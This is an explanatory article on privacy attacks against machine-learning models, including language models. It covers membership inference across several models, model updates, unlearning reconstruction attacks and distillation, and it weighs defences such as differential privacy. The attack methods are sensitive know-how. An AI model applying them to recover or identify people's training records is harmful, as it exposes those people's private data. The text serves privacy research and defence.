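| Data | Tasks | AUC, best single model | AUC, all three models |
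|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace (faces) | Age, gender, race | 0.793 (race) | 0.925 |
| FairFace (faces) | Age group, gender, race | 0.758 (age group) | 0.863 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | Gender, open mouth, big nose | 0.649 (nose) | 0.732 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | Diagnosis, patient's age, place on the body | 0.829 (place) | 0.886 |
| Blog posts | Author's gender, age, star sign | 0.832 (star sign) | 0.888 |

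The three skin models had different architectures, so the effect does not require models to share one. Each blog-post model was a copy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model, fine-tuned for one task.

The models that leak the most seem to be those that had to memorise their training data. The model that predicted a skin lesion's location from 13 body parts was right only 29% of the time, yet it exposed its training images more than the much more accurate diagnosis model did. Blog posts rarely reveal their author's star sign, so the star-sign model probably memorised many of its answers.

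A model can also look safe on its own and still contribute to a combined attack. Attacked alone, the skin model that predicted age gave an AUC of 0.521, close to guessing, but its outputs accounted for 6.8% of the total feature importance in the combined attack's classifier. A hospital that tests each model separately can therefore underestimate what the set reveals.

The gains are smaller at strict thresholds. On UTKFace, the joint attack found 10.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, while an attack on the race model alone found 5.1%. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the figures were 72.8% and 31.5%.

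On CelebA, the researchers also combined the three models using a newer method, RMIA, which compares a record's likelihood ratio with those of about 40,000 other records. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 8.7% of members using all three models and 6.0% using the nose model alone. At 0.1%, it identified 1.7% and 1.8%, so the extra models did not help. This version of the attack takes a geometric mean of the three models' ratios, which gives the nearly uninformative gender model as much weight as the nose model.

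### Does it matter which models are released together?

According to the third theorem, models with less correlated signals should reveal more together. Huang and colleagues tested this by pairing CelebA's gender classifier with each of six other classifiers. For each pair, they measured how differently the two networks represent the training photographs and how much the partner raised the AUC. In 14 of the 15 possible comparisons between partners, the one that differed more from the gender classifier raised the AUC more. The nose classifier, which differed most, raised it by 0.158, and the hat classifier, which differed least, raised it by 0.017.

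Most of this can be explained more simply by how much each partner leaks alone. In all 15 comparisons between two of the six partners, the one that leaks more alone also leaks more as part of a pair. The gender classifier alone gave an AUC of 0.531, and adding the nose classifier raised it to 0.689, but the nose classifier alone already gave 0.642. Measured against the better model in each pair, the gains are only about 0.02 to 0.05. The experiment can't separate the effect of the models being different from the effect of adding a leaky model.

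Increasing the number of CelebA models from three to six gave better evidence that signals accumulate. The AUC rose from 0.656 with three models to 0.706 with four, 0.743 with five and 0.782 with six, which is well above what any of the six gave alone in the pairing experiment.

Conti, Li and Picek (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Data Points Under Multiple Membership Inference Attacks*, retrained target models on unchanged data with a new random start. If the target was heavily overfitted (fitted to its training records much better than to new ones), this changed which records were vulnerable less than retraining the attacker's own models did. That is a reason to expect strong correlation between what models trained for the same task reveal, so a second model may expose many of the same people again.

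### How far the results carry over

The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the figures for similar tasks differ between experiments in the same paper. With the same three CelebA tasks, the joint AUC is 0.732 in the main experiment and 0.656 in the test that adds models. The lower figure is barely above 0.649, the AUC for attacking the nose model alone in the main experiment. For UTKFace, the joint AUC is 0.925 in one place and 0.960 in another, with the same type of network and number of training passes, and 0.879 for a smaller network. In every comparison, though, the joint attack had a higher AUC than the attacks on single models.

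The models were also easy to attack. The image models were trained for 50 or more passes over their data. The seven CelebA models used for the pairing test were right on at least 99.6% of their training photographs, while the nose model was right on 80% of new ones. The language model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained for 10 passes over a few thousand posts. These experiments do not show how much several large language models would reveal together if they were trained on most of their text only once.

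The attacker needs similar data, the correct answers for the target record on every task, and the knowledge that the models share a dataset, which is often public. Facebook documents that the models in its Detectron2 library for detecting objects, outlining them and locating body joints were all trained on COCO, a public image collection. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, two different developers each offer a model trained on SQuAD, a public set of questions and answers. When different developers release models trained on the same data, no single developer controls how many models an attacker can combine.

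### Hiding probabilities and adding noise

If the owner returns only labels, without probabilities, the attacker can still test how stable each label is. Predictions tend to be steadier for photographs a model trained on. Huang and colleagues made 30 copies of each face with slight random noise and counted how often the predicted race, gender and age bracket changed. This attack reached an AUC of 0.694 with the best single model and 0.775 with all three. Hiding the probabilities weakened the attack and raised the number of queries to each model from one to 31, but did not stop it.

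Differentially private training worked much better in their test. They trained three small UTKFace networks without noise, with moderate noise and with stronger noise:

| Training | AUC, all three models | Race model's accuracy | Age model's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.879 | 76.6% | 7.5 years |
| ε ≈ 635 | 0.550 | 72.0% | 8.7 years |
| ε ≈ 22.7 | 0.519 | 67.0% | 10.2 years |

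Neither value of ε gives a meaningful guarantee, and if the 22.7 applies to each model, basic composition raises the total for three models to about 68. The evidence for protection therefore comes from the one attack the researchers tested, and a better attack might get around the defence. The researchers also trained the attacker's imitation models without noise. An attacker who knew about the defence could add the same noise when training them, which might make the attack stronger.

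### Several models for the same task

Developers often train several networks on the same data for the same task and average their answers, because the average is usually more accurate. This is a deep ensemble, and the networks differ only in their random starting parameters. (Ensembles whose models train on separate parts of the data work differently and can serve as a defence.)

An outsider who queries a deep ensemble sees only the average of its models' outputs, so the theorem that more models never help the owner does not apply. Even so, Rezaei, Shafiq and Liu (2021), in *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble*, found that averaging usually makes it easier to tell whether a record was in the training data, although it could have hidden this by smoothing out each network's quirks.

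They traced the effect to agreement among the models. Suppose ten pneumonia models have all trained on a certain X-ray, and all ten answer "pneumonia" with 95% confidence, so the average is also 95%. On a similar X-ray that none of them trained on, seven might answer "pneumonia" with 95% confidence while three give it only 20%, which lowers the average to 72.5%. An attacker who queried only one of those seven would see 95% for both images. More models tend to get the answer right on training records, and averaging makes this visible as a difference in confidence.

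Rezaei and colleagues measured this on networks trained on CIFAR-10, using an attack that corrects for how hard each image is. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 0.78% of members with one model, 2.42% with two, 4.88% with five and 6.56% with ten. On three other datasets, including the handwritten digits of MNIST, ensembles had little effect on accuracy or privacy because the models rarely disagreed.

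Attacks that add noise to the input and measure how the label changes usually became weaker against ensembles, whose labels are more stable than a single network's. But in the label-only test by Huang and colleagues, the attacker saw each model's label separately and did better with more models.

As a remedy, Rezaei and colleagues propose using the average only to choose the answer. The ensemble then reports the highest confidence that any single model gives that answer. In the example above, both X-rays would get 95%. Accuracy does not change, and the share of members found by the attack on the ten-model ensemble fell from 6.56% to 0.19%. But this works only if the owner keeps the individual models private, because someone who has all ten can calculate the average.

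An owner may have reasons to publish several models trained on the same data. Auditors may want to see the alternatives a bank or hospital considered, and an owner with many equally good models can switch to another when an attacker learns how to fool the current one. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines what publishing several models reveals. A Rashomon set consists of all models whose performance is within a small margin of the best.

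Researchers trained sets of small decision trees, which classify a record by asking a few yes-or-no questions, on 100 records at a time. They then gave up to 200 of the trees to a program that searches for a dataset consistent with all of them. Each tree rules out some datasets that could not have produced it, so the reconstruction became more accurate as the number of trees grew. Accuracy also improved faster when the trees' predictions differed more. Trees that classified nearly every record the same way as the best tree revealed less.

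Hsu and colleagues caution that learning more about the data as a whole does not necessarily make membership inference easier. Changing a few records in a large dataset barely affects which models belong to the set, so publishing the set need not reveal whether one person was included. That argument is weaker for a dataset of 100 records, where a good reconstruction would itself identify members.

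### One network with several outputs

Instead of training three separate models, the hospital could train one network that processes every X-ray and add a small output layer for each task. Huang and colleagues compared the two designs on UTKFace:

| | One shared network | Three separate models |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, attack on all outputs | 0.799 | 0.960 |
| AUC, attack on race output only | 0.529 | 0.844 |
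| Gender accuracy | 80.9% | 87.5% |
| Race accuracy | 62.5% | 75.4% |
| Average error in age | 7.3 years | 7.2 years |

The shared network leaked less, and combining its outputs hardly helped the attacker, since the age output alone gave 0.778. But the network was also much worse at recognising gender and race, so it may have leaked less partly because it fitted its training data less closely.

*MTL-Leak* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite. Across six shared-network designs and two datasets, models that learned several tasks were more vulnerable to both membership inference and model extraction than models that learned one. The choice of comparison does not fully explain the conflict, because in the UTKFace test the shared network leaked less than the separate race model did on its own. How closely each network fits its data probably matters more than whether the tasks share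 a network.

The shared part can also leak information on its own. It turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding, which the output layers use. Some owners let customers query the embeddings directly so that customers can add their own output layers. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios and colleagues, 2025) tests whether embeddings reveal which tasks a network trained on. In some experiments, each task corresponded to one person, as when an app adapts photo tagging to each user, so identifying the task meant identifying the person.

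The attacker takes a few photographs of someone, obtains the network's embeddings of them and measures how strongly the embeddings are related. For example, he can take the dot product of each pair and average the absolute values. Unusually strong relationships suggest that the network trained on that person. The attack needs no imitation models and takes about a tenth of a second.

The attack worked much better when the attacker had the actual training records. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker with eight of a person's training photographs from CelebA identified 61.2% of the people in the training data. With four other photographs of each person, the attacker identified 2.9%. For users of the programming forum Stack Overflow, the figures were 98.5% with training posts and 8.2% with other posts. Part of the gap may arise because the attacker without training records had half as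 many samples.

The gap almost disappeared when each task was a topic, such as whether a post is about the language Python. At one fixed threshold, the attack identified 19.9% of the training topics from training posts and 19.6% from new ones, with almost no false positives. An outsider could therefore learn what subjects a company's model covers without any of the company's data, which makes the attack close to property inference.

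The attack worked even though Abascal and colleagues clipped gradients during training. They suggest differential privacy with a user's whole contribution as the privacy unit, since the attack combines evidence from several of that user's records.

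## What do successive versions of a model reveal?

Even a hospital with only one pneumonia model may give attackers several versions to compare. If the hospital updates the model every month as new X-rays arrive, an attacker who keeps querying it will have answers from twelve versions after a year. Two successive versions share most of their training data, so differences between their answers can help identify the few records that changed.

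Two versions of a simple average can reveal one person's record. Suppose a company with ten employees publishes their average salary, 50,000. One of them leaves, and the company publishes the new average, 48,000. The ten salaries added up to 10 × 50,000 = 500,000 and the remaining nine add up to 9 × 48,000 = 432,000, so the person who left earned 68,000. Her salary can't be calculated from either average alone. Subtracting one release from another to isolate what changed is called a differencing attack.

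The subtraction also works when people join in groups. If m₄ is the average after four equal batches of people and m₅ the average after five, the fifth batch's average is 5m₅ − 4m₄. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) shows how much this helps membership inference. After ten batches of 100 people, an attacker who sees only the latest average must detect one person's effect among 1,000, while one who also saw the averages just before and after her batch arrived must detect it among only 100. Later batches don't hide her, because the attacker can ignore the later averages.

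### Models updated with new records

A trained model is more complicated than an average, and an outsider usually sees only its answers. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tests whether differencing still works under these conditions. In its setup, an owner trains a model and later updates it with a batch of new records. The attacker can query both versions but can't see their parameters. Given a record that is equally likely to come from the new batch or to be a fresh one from the same source, the attacker must decide which it is.

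The attack compares the loss on the record under the two versions. Suppose the loss on an unusual X-ray falls from 2.0 to 0.5 after the update, while the loss on an ordinary X-ray is 0.1 both times. The ordinary X-ray seems more likely to be a training record if the attacker looks only at the new version, because its loss is lower, but the change in loss correctly points to the unusual one. The old version replaces LiRA's "out" models, so the attacker doesn't have to train them.

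The attacker can compare a record's loss before and after a model update by subtracting one value from the other or dividing one by the other. The better method depends on how training changes the loss. Jagielski and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, a single point f that training moves towards a record x. If the loss is the squared distance between them, one training step with learning rate η moves f to f − 2η(f − x). This multiplies the loss by (1 − 2η)², which is 0.64 at η = 0.1, for any record x. A ratio of 0.64 therefore identifies the training record. If the loss is the plain distance, a step lowers it by the fixed amount η, so the difference identifies the record. On real models, neither method was always better.

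Their clearest result came from FMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. The original model was a simple classifier trained on 1,000 pictures, and it did almost as well on new pictures as on its training data. Without the old version, the best attack was right 52% of the time. With both versions, it was right 79% of the time after an update of ten pictures and 70% after an update of 320, so collecting records into larger batches reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

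The 79% figure assumes that the attacker has a pool containing the whole new batch mixed with an equal number of other records, and uses it to choose a threshold. A real attacker is unlikely to have such a pool, but this may not matter much. In a simpler attack that used only the ratio of losses, an attacker with the pool was right 71% of the time, and one who instead chose the threshold by training a single imitation model was right 72% of the time. The attacker with the imitation model was right 68% of the time on CIFAR-10, 60% on film reviews and 58% on shopping records. In these tests, the owner updated the model on the new records alone, and simple attacks that used only the new version were right at most 53% of the time.

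Owners often update a model because the data have changed, for instance when a hospital buys a new type of scanner. To test this, Jagielski and colleagues trained a model to distinguish animals from vehicles, then updated it with 50 pictures in which birds replaced cats and cars replaced aeroplanes. The attack's accuracy rose from 56% for the smallest shift in the data to 69% for the largest. The members and non-members came from the same new mix, so the attack could not succeed just by recognising the new kind of picture. The researchers attribute the rise to the model having to fit the new records closely when it does badly on them at first.

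This explanation does not account for all the results. The old model already handled dogs and trucks well, and when these replaced cats and cars, the attack's accuracy fell from 69% to 56% as the shift grew. The smallest of these easy shifts exposed new records about as much as the largest hard one.

Leakage also depends on how the owner updates the model. The owner can continue training the old version on the new records alone, or on all old and new records together. Using all the data usually leaked less for small batches. For large batches, using only the new records could leak less, partly because the researchers used a lower learning rate for that method. On CIFAR-10, increasing the batch from 250 to 8,000 pictures lowered the attack's accuracy by 10 percentage points when the owner trained on new records alone, but by only 2 points when the owner used everything. On the shopping records,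 training on new records alone leaked less even at the smallest batch size. An owner would have to test both methods on their own data.

### How much protection does differential privacy leave?

Jagielski and colleagues also used their attack to audit differentially private updates. The formal ε is an upper bound on the privacy loss, and a successful attack gives a lower bound. Under pure differential privacy, an attack's accuracy can be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and the same limit applies to the share of flagged records that are members. If 60% of the flagged records are members, ε must be at least ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

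For updates on new records alone, the audit's lower limits on ε were between a little over a quarter and a half of the formal values, which ranged from 0.12 to 1.09. Earlier audits of single models had found gaps of 5 to 10 times between the two. An owner who updates a model this way therefore can't count on real attacks being much weaker than the guarantee allows. For updates on all the data, the audit detected no leak, though this doesn't prove that there was none.

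An auditor who can see the parameters of every version can detect leaks that other audits, such as one of the final version alone, can miss. Michel and colleagues tested an attack that plants an unusual record in one stage of training, then looks for its effect by comparing the parameters from just before and just after that stage. They trained the model at ε = 8 and released up to ten versions. As the number of versions grew, this was the only attack they tested that still detected a leak.

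### Finding out when someone's data was used

With several versions, an attacker can also try to infer when a record entered the training data. If a hospital adds patients to a disease dataset when they are diagnosed, that date reveals roughly when someone fell ill. On CIFAR-10, after eight updates, the attack by Jagielski and colleagues was right 38.1% of the time about both whether a picture belonged to an update and which update that was, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

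Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Timing is Everything*, extend this to records that enter and leave the training data repeatedly. They give the example of an online service that trains on users' recent queries. Someone who is ill may ask many medical questions for a few weeks, then recover and have the questions removed. An attacker who works out when the questions were in the training data learns when the person was ill.

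Comparing neighbouring versions of a model can give the wrong date for when a text entered or left the training data. Fu and colleagues followed one text through 80 versions of a small language model. The text left the training data at version 36 and returned at version 70. In between, the model's confidence on the text fluctuated, sometimes by as much as at the real changes, and the method of Jagielski and colleagues placed the return at version 40. Fu and colleagues' attack instead trains a small network to analyse the whole series of confidence values, using imitation models whose training history is known. They found it significantly more accurate than the older methods.

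Old versions of a model are often easy to access. Fu and colleagues point out that OpenAI offers dated versions of its models, and that some business platforms let customers query several versions at once. In federated learning, participants receive a new version of the joint model every round. Withdrawing old versions helps only against later attackers, because earlier ones may have saved the models' answers, and an owner can't recall parameters already downloaded. Releasing fewer versions gives outsiders a less precise idea of when a record entered or left the training data, and they can't detect a record that enters and leaves between two versions they have queried.

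### Deleting a record can reveal it

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data deleted. If a model has trained on that data, traces remain in its parameters even after the original file is deleted. Unlearning means changing the model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on a particular record. The most thorough way is to retrain from scratch without the record, and other methods try to approximate the result with less computation.

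Retraining a model to remove a record someone wanted deleted gives an attacker two versions whose training data differ only by that record. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the attacker can sometimes recover the whole record by comparing the two.

Their attack is easiest to follow for linear regression, which predicts an outcome y by adding up a person's features x, each multiplied by a weight. The vector β holds the weights. Training chooses weights that make the squared errors as small as possible, usually with a small penalty λ on large weights. If X is the table of everyone's features and Y the list of their outcomes, the best weights before deletion, β⁺, satisfy

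Cβ⁺ = XᵀY, where C = XᵀX + λI.

The matrix C, which Bertran and colleagues call the regularised covariance matrix, records how the features vary together. Deleting one person with features x and outcome y removes her contribution from both sides, so the new weights β⁻ satisfy

(C − xxᵀ)β⁻ = XᵀY − yx.

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − xᵀβ⁻)x.

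The bracket on the right is a single number, the new model's error on the deleted person. Multiplying the change in the weights by C therefore gives her record, scaled by that number. Regressions normally include a constant feature that equals 1 for everyone, so the attacker can remove the scaling by dividing the result by its entry for that feature.

Suppose a hospital predicts length of stay from a severity score using three patients. Their scores are 0, 2 and 4, and they stayed 1, 3 and 2 days. With no penalty, the model is

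days = 1.5 + 0.25 × score.

The third patient asks for deletion, and the retrained model is

days = 1 + 1 × score.

The weight on the score was 0.75 lower before the deletion, and the constant was 0.5 higher. For these patients, C contains the sum of the squared scores (20), the sum of the scores (6) and the number of patients (3). Multiplying gives

- for the score, 20 × (−0.75) + 6 × 0.5 = −12
- for the constant, 6 × (−0.75) + 3 × 0.5 = −3.

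Dividing −12 by −3 gives 4, the deleted patient's score. The −3 is also the new model's error on her, and the model predicts a stay of 5 days, so she stayed 2.

A real attacker doesn't know C but can estimate it from public records of similar people. If the estimate is too large or too small overall, the error cancels in the division. Bertran and colleagues tried this on models that predict income from US census survey data for three states, and recovered the deleted records almost perfectly.

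The attack worked even though the researchers fully retrained the model after each deletion, so an unlearning method that imitates retraining more closely would not stop it. The model would not normally worry an owner, because it explained only about 30% of the variation in incomes and LiRA was little better than guessing at identifying members from a single version. A hospital that tested each version separately could conclude that both were safe.

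For other models, the subtraction is only approximate. An attacker can multiply the change in parameters by a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss, which roughly gives the gradient of the deleted record. Attackers can often recover a record from its gradient. On image classifiers with a single trained layer, the reconstructions closely resembled the deleted pictures. On some support vector machines, a simple type of classifier, the attack did no better than picking the public record whose prediction changed most. For large networks, the full matrix is too big to compute, though there are ways to avoid storing it.

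Researchers have since attacked larger models. *TRACE* (2026) reconstructs text that an owner has removed from a language model by approximate unlearning. It compares the model's parameters before and after unlearning to find words that probably occurred in the deleted text, then assembles them into fluent passages. *WARP* (2025) deals with unlearning methods that also train on the remaining records, which mixes the gradients of the remaining and deleted records. Its attack improves reconstruction by filtering out the gradient directions that the remaining records explain.

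*Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) found that attackers reconstructed deleted data better with access to both the original model and the version after forgetting than with the original alone. One of the attacks compared reconstructed deleted chest X-rays with a cosine similarity of 0.897, where 1 means the same pattern of pixels. The figure is hard to interpret because any two chest X-rays look somewhat alike.

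An owner can block Bertran and colleagues' attack by keeping the parameters private. But owners often keep old versions of a model to undo a bad update or carry out an audit, and anyone who gains access to the archive then has both sets of parameters.

### Identifying deleted records from answers alone

Private parameters do not prevent membership inference. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an attacker queries a model before and after a deletion and feeds both sets of probabilities to a classifier, which he has trained on imitation models. The classifier decides whether the record was deleted or had never been in the training data. The researchers retrained each model from scratch after deleting one record, usually from a set of 5,000. These are some of the AUCs:

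| Data and model | Original version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram data, logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Traffic accidents, decision tree | 0.501 | 0.929 |
| Incomes, decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet (a large network) | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 (a large network) | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| MNIST, small network | 0.496 | 0.511 |

In the first three rows, a record was almost impossible to identify until its owner deleted it. Decision trees were especially vulnerable, perhaps because removing one record can change how the tree splits the data. The small MNIST network revealed almost nothing even with both versions, so the risk depends heavily on the type of model.

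Processing many deletions at once gives some protection. For the Instagram model, the attack's AUC fell from 0.972 for a single deletion to 0.842 when the owner deleted 0.2% of the records together. Adding new records at the same time weakened the attack only slightly. But with larger batches, people wait longer for their data to be removed.

Hiding most of the probabilities hardly helped. When the Instagram model returned only its highest probability, the attack's AUC was still about 0.95. Returning only the label reduced it to about 0.55, although Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker can estimate the probabilities by sending many altered copies of a record. Training both versions with differential privacy at ε = 4.64 lowered the AUC to about 0.52 but also made the models less accurate.

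### People who did not ask for deletion

Someone who asks for deletion can decide to accept these risks, but the people whose records stay have no say. Chen and colleagues found that a deletion made the remaining records slightly easier to identify, though the AUC stayed below 0.6. Their experiments measured average effects after random deletions, and an attacker who chooses what to delete can have a much larger effect.

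*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) begins by using the median to show how deleting one person's record can reveal another's. Suppose five employees earn 30,000, 42,000, 50,000, 61,000 and 75,000, and the company publishes the median salary, 50,000. Alice, who earns 61,000, then has her record deleted, which leaves 42,000 and 50,000 as the two middle salaries. If the company publishes the lower one as the new median, Alice learns that someone else earns 42,000. She could not have learned this without deleting her own record.

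Cohen and colleagues add an example that releases averages, to show that the leak doesn't depend on a median being somebody's exact salary. The k-means method divides data into groups and publishes each group's average, called its centre. An attacker who contributed records to the right-hand group deletes one of them, which shifts that group's centre to the left. A record near the boundary may then switch from the left group to the right one. If the left group had 10 records with an average of 20 and now has 9 with an average of 19, the record that switched has the value 200 − 171 = 29. The attacker can often work out the group sizes because they have to be whole numbers. In simulations, the attack exposed other people's values several times in a single run.

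In the strongest result, Cohen and colleagues construct a task that an owner can solve once with differential privacy, but that exposes almost the whole dataset if the owner retrains after every deletion. The owner has to approximately answer one block of a long list of questions about how many records belong to various groups. The number of dummy records in the dataset determines which block. An attacker who contributed the dummies deletes them a few at a time and gets every block in turn. The noise added to the answers can hide individual records in any one block, but all the answers together determine nearly every record. The number of dummies has to grow with the dataset, but it can grow extremely slowly. The theorem shows that perfect retraining can't guarantee the privacy of those who remain, though it doesn't show that ordinary models fail this badly, because the task was built for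 the proof.

Differential privacy across all versions would prevent the attack, but the privacy loss adds up for the people who stay. If the hospital retrains on all its records twelve times, each time at ε = 1, a patient who was in every training set has a total ε of 12 under basic composition, which is almost no guarantee, while a patient who was only in the first has a total of 1. Each deletion request can therefore trigger a retraining that weakens the guarantee for everyone who remains. Michel and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by using each record in only one stage of training, but a hospital that has to retrain from scratch can't do that. Keeping the total small requires more noise, and Cohen and colleagues cite proofs that for some tasks this noise makes repeated answers useless, even though a single answer can be accurate.

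They propose a weaker requirement that protects only the remaining people. A procedure is "undeleted-safe" if someone who knows only the first release and the deleted records could simulate all the later releases. Those releases then reveal nothing more about anyone who stayed.

For example, the company could publish its total salary bill once with random noise, say 503,000 instead of 500,000. When the employee who earns 68,000 leaves, the company subtracts her exact salary and publishes 435,000. Anyone can work out what she earned, but they learn nothing new about the other nine employees. The company adds noise only once, so the error does not grow with the number of deletions. Differential privacy for everyone, including those who leave, would require an error that grows with the logarithm of the number of deletions.

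The definition does not limit what the first release reveals, and it does not require any deletion. An owner who publishes one answer and ignores every deletion request satisfies it, so it needs to be paired with a separate rule about deletion. The definition is also hard to apply to the hospital's pneumonia model. The approach Cohen and colleagues recommend works for models that an owner can compute from a small set of sums. The owner adds noise to the sums once and subtracts each deleted person's share. Neural networks generally can't be computed this way.

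## What do derived models reveal about their parent and its data?

Suppose the hospital wants to give other clinics a pneumonia model without exposing the patients in its 10,000 X-rays. It could use distillation, keeping its own model private as the teacher and releasing a student model trained to match the teacher's probabilities on public X-rays. The student would never train on the hospital's X-rays.

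### Distillation as a privacy measure

Several researchers have proposed protecting private records with distillation, in which a student model learns from the answers of a teacher model trained on those records. The student learns about the records only through the teacher's answers, so the best attack on the student can't beat the best attack on the teacher. The owner can also train the teacher without noise, which keeps both models accurate. But plain distillation doesn't formally limit how much private information reaches the student, unlike schemes that train many teachers on separate data and add noise to their votes.

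In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) measured how much a distilled student model reveals about its teacher's training data. After removing near-duplicates from CIFAR-10, they set aside 30,000 pictures for training teachers and 14,725 others for distillation. Their attack applies LiRA to teacher training and distillation together. The attacker trains imitation teachers with and without the target record, distils each into an imitation student, and checks which group the real student's answer resembles more.

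Distillation made the attack less accurate on average, but it gave some records almost no protection. For 5% of the records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5 points on shopping records and 4 points on hospital records. The teacher and the student tended to expose the same records most. A hospital that looked only at the average could conclude that distillation had worked even though its most unusual patients were nearly as exposed as before.

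### How a record leaks through answers about other records

To find out how the information reaches the student, Jagielski and colleagues built an attack that uses only the teacher's outputs on the pictures chosen for distillation and never queries a model on the target record.

One of the attack's targets was a photograph of a red parrot, labelled "bird". A teacher trained on it becomes slightly more likely to classify other reddish pictures as birds. Using the teacher's answers on ten such pictures, only two of which showed birds, the attack correctly determined whether the parrot photograph was in the training data 73% of the time. Each answer can be very weak evidence, but the attacker can combine them by multiplying their likelihood ratios, as with answers from several models. Ten independent ratios of 1.1 multiply to about 2.6, enough to raise an attacker's confidence from 50% to 72%.

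The attack measures the probability of the target's label on other pictures, such as the probability of "bird" for a picture of a red car, and uses only the ten pictures that the target affects most. Without these two choices, it did no better than guessing. Even with both, and with 4,000 imitation models, it found only about 0.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Most records are therefore safe from this indirect attack, though a few are very exposed.

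Attacking the student model worked better than attacking the answers it was trained on, even though the student can't contain more information than those answers. Training probably combines traces of the target scattered across those answers, so the attacker can read them from a single student answer about the target.

Three conditions made the attacks stronger:

- **Similar data.** When the researchers put the near-duplicates back, teacher records that had a near-copy in the distillation set became easier to identify. The hospital should therefore check that its public X-rays don't include other images of its own patients.
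- **Poisoning.** An attacker who added mislabelled copies of a record to the teacher's training data made that record easier to identify in the teacher, and the teacher's answers passed on the added exposure.
- **High temperature.** Developers often divide the teacher's scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 4, an answer of 95% to 5% becomes about 68% to 32%, which makes small differences between unlikely classes more visible to the student. Lowering the temperature from 4 to 0.1 cut the true-positive rate by a factor of about four, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

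Distillation also did little to protect the records used to train the student. A copy made without the owner's consent is a student too, so whoever made it can use it to look for the original's training records without querying the original again.

### Students that are language models

Language models leak in the same way. Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, fine-tuned teachers on 5,500 private instructions and answers, then distilled them into students using 5,500 others from the same collection. All six distillation methods they tried leaked information about the teacher's private records. One attack's AUC on those records ranged from 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the method. Smaller students leaked less but were also less capable.

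The leak was much weaker when few false positives were allowed. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the attacks on the largest GPT-2 student found 7.4% of members on average, compared with 5% for guessing. That average includes some weak attacks, so a determined attacker could do better.

Distilled models seem to memorise little of the text that their teachers memorised word for word. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million web passages. They then trained two models with 1.4 billion parameters on the same passages, one by distillation (the student) and one in the ordinary way. In the 50-token test, the teacher reproduced 0.33% of the passages, the ordinary small model 0.17% and the student 0.07%. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinary small model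 had not, and the student reproduced only 18 of them.

One proposed explanation is that ordinary training pushes a model to give the actual next token a high probability, even in passages that a small model can't otherwise predict, whereas distillation lets the student stay uncertain. Higher temperatures reduced this kind of memorisation, but they made membership inference easier in experiments by Jagielski and colleagues. An owner therefore can't assume that a temperature that reduces memorisation also protects against membership inference.

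A student trained on the teacher's text instead of the teacher's probabilities inherited 50 of the 1,955 passages. This is the method available to outsiders who can see only a model's text. Any memorised passage that the teacher outputs goes directly into the student's training data. However, the researchers prompted the teacher with the openings of its own training passages, which an outsider would often not have.

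### On-policy distillation

Zhang and colleagues also found that membership inference became easier when the student trained on text it had generated. For the largest GPT-2 student, the AUC rose from 0.69 with no such text to 0.76 when it trained only on such text.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes on-policy distillation as training in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model supplies guidance along the way, typically the probabilities it would give each possible next token. If the student makes a mistake halfway through a calculation, it learns how the teacher would continue from there. The developer may also show the teacher information that the student doesn't get, such as a correct solution.

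*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the student reveals which prompts and reference answers the developer used in this process. These records need not be in the teacher's own training data. For example, a hospital might give the student only descriptions of cases, while the teacher also gets the doctors' confidential notes. An attacker who already has one patient's description and notes could try to find out whether the hospital used them.

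The usual loss-based test checks whether the student gives the reference answer a high probability. Ordinary fine-tuning raises that probability directly, but on-policy distillation changes how the student continues its own text and may hardly change the probability of the reference answer. On one mathematics model, the loss test had an AUC of 0.516, where 0.5 is chance. Averaging the loss over new text from the student gave 0.502, because only a few tokens carried a signal and training on similar problems had raised many of the same probabilities.

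The new attack, called Leaky, looks for those few tokens:

1. Train eight reference models in the same way on similar data, without the candidate records.
2. Give the student the candidate's prompt and reference answer, and have it write eight responses.
3. For every token in the responses, calculate the gap d = ln p − ln q. Here p is the probability the student gives the token, and q is the highest probability that any reference model gives it. For this step, the models get the prompt but not the reference answer.
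4. Count positive gaps in full and negative gaps at 4% of their size, then average them.

Suppose the student gives one token a probability of 40% and the best reference model gives it 20%, a gap in log probability of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For each of nine other tokens, the student gives 30% and the best reference model 45%, a gap of about −0.41. The plain average over the ten tokens is −0.30 because the nine negative gaps outweigh the one informative token. Scaling the negative gaps to 4% of their size raises the score to about +0.05.

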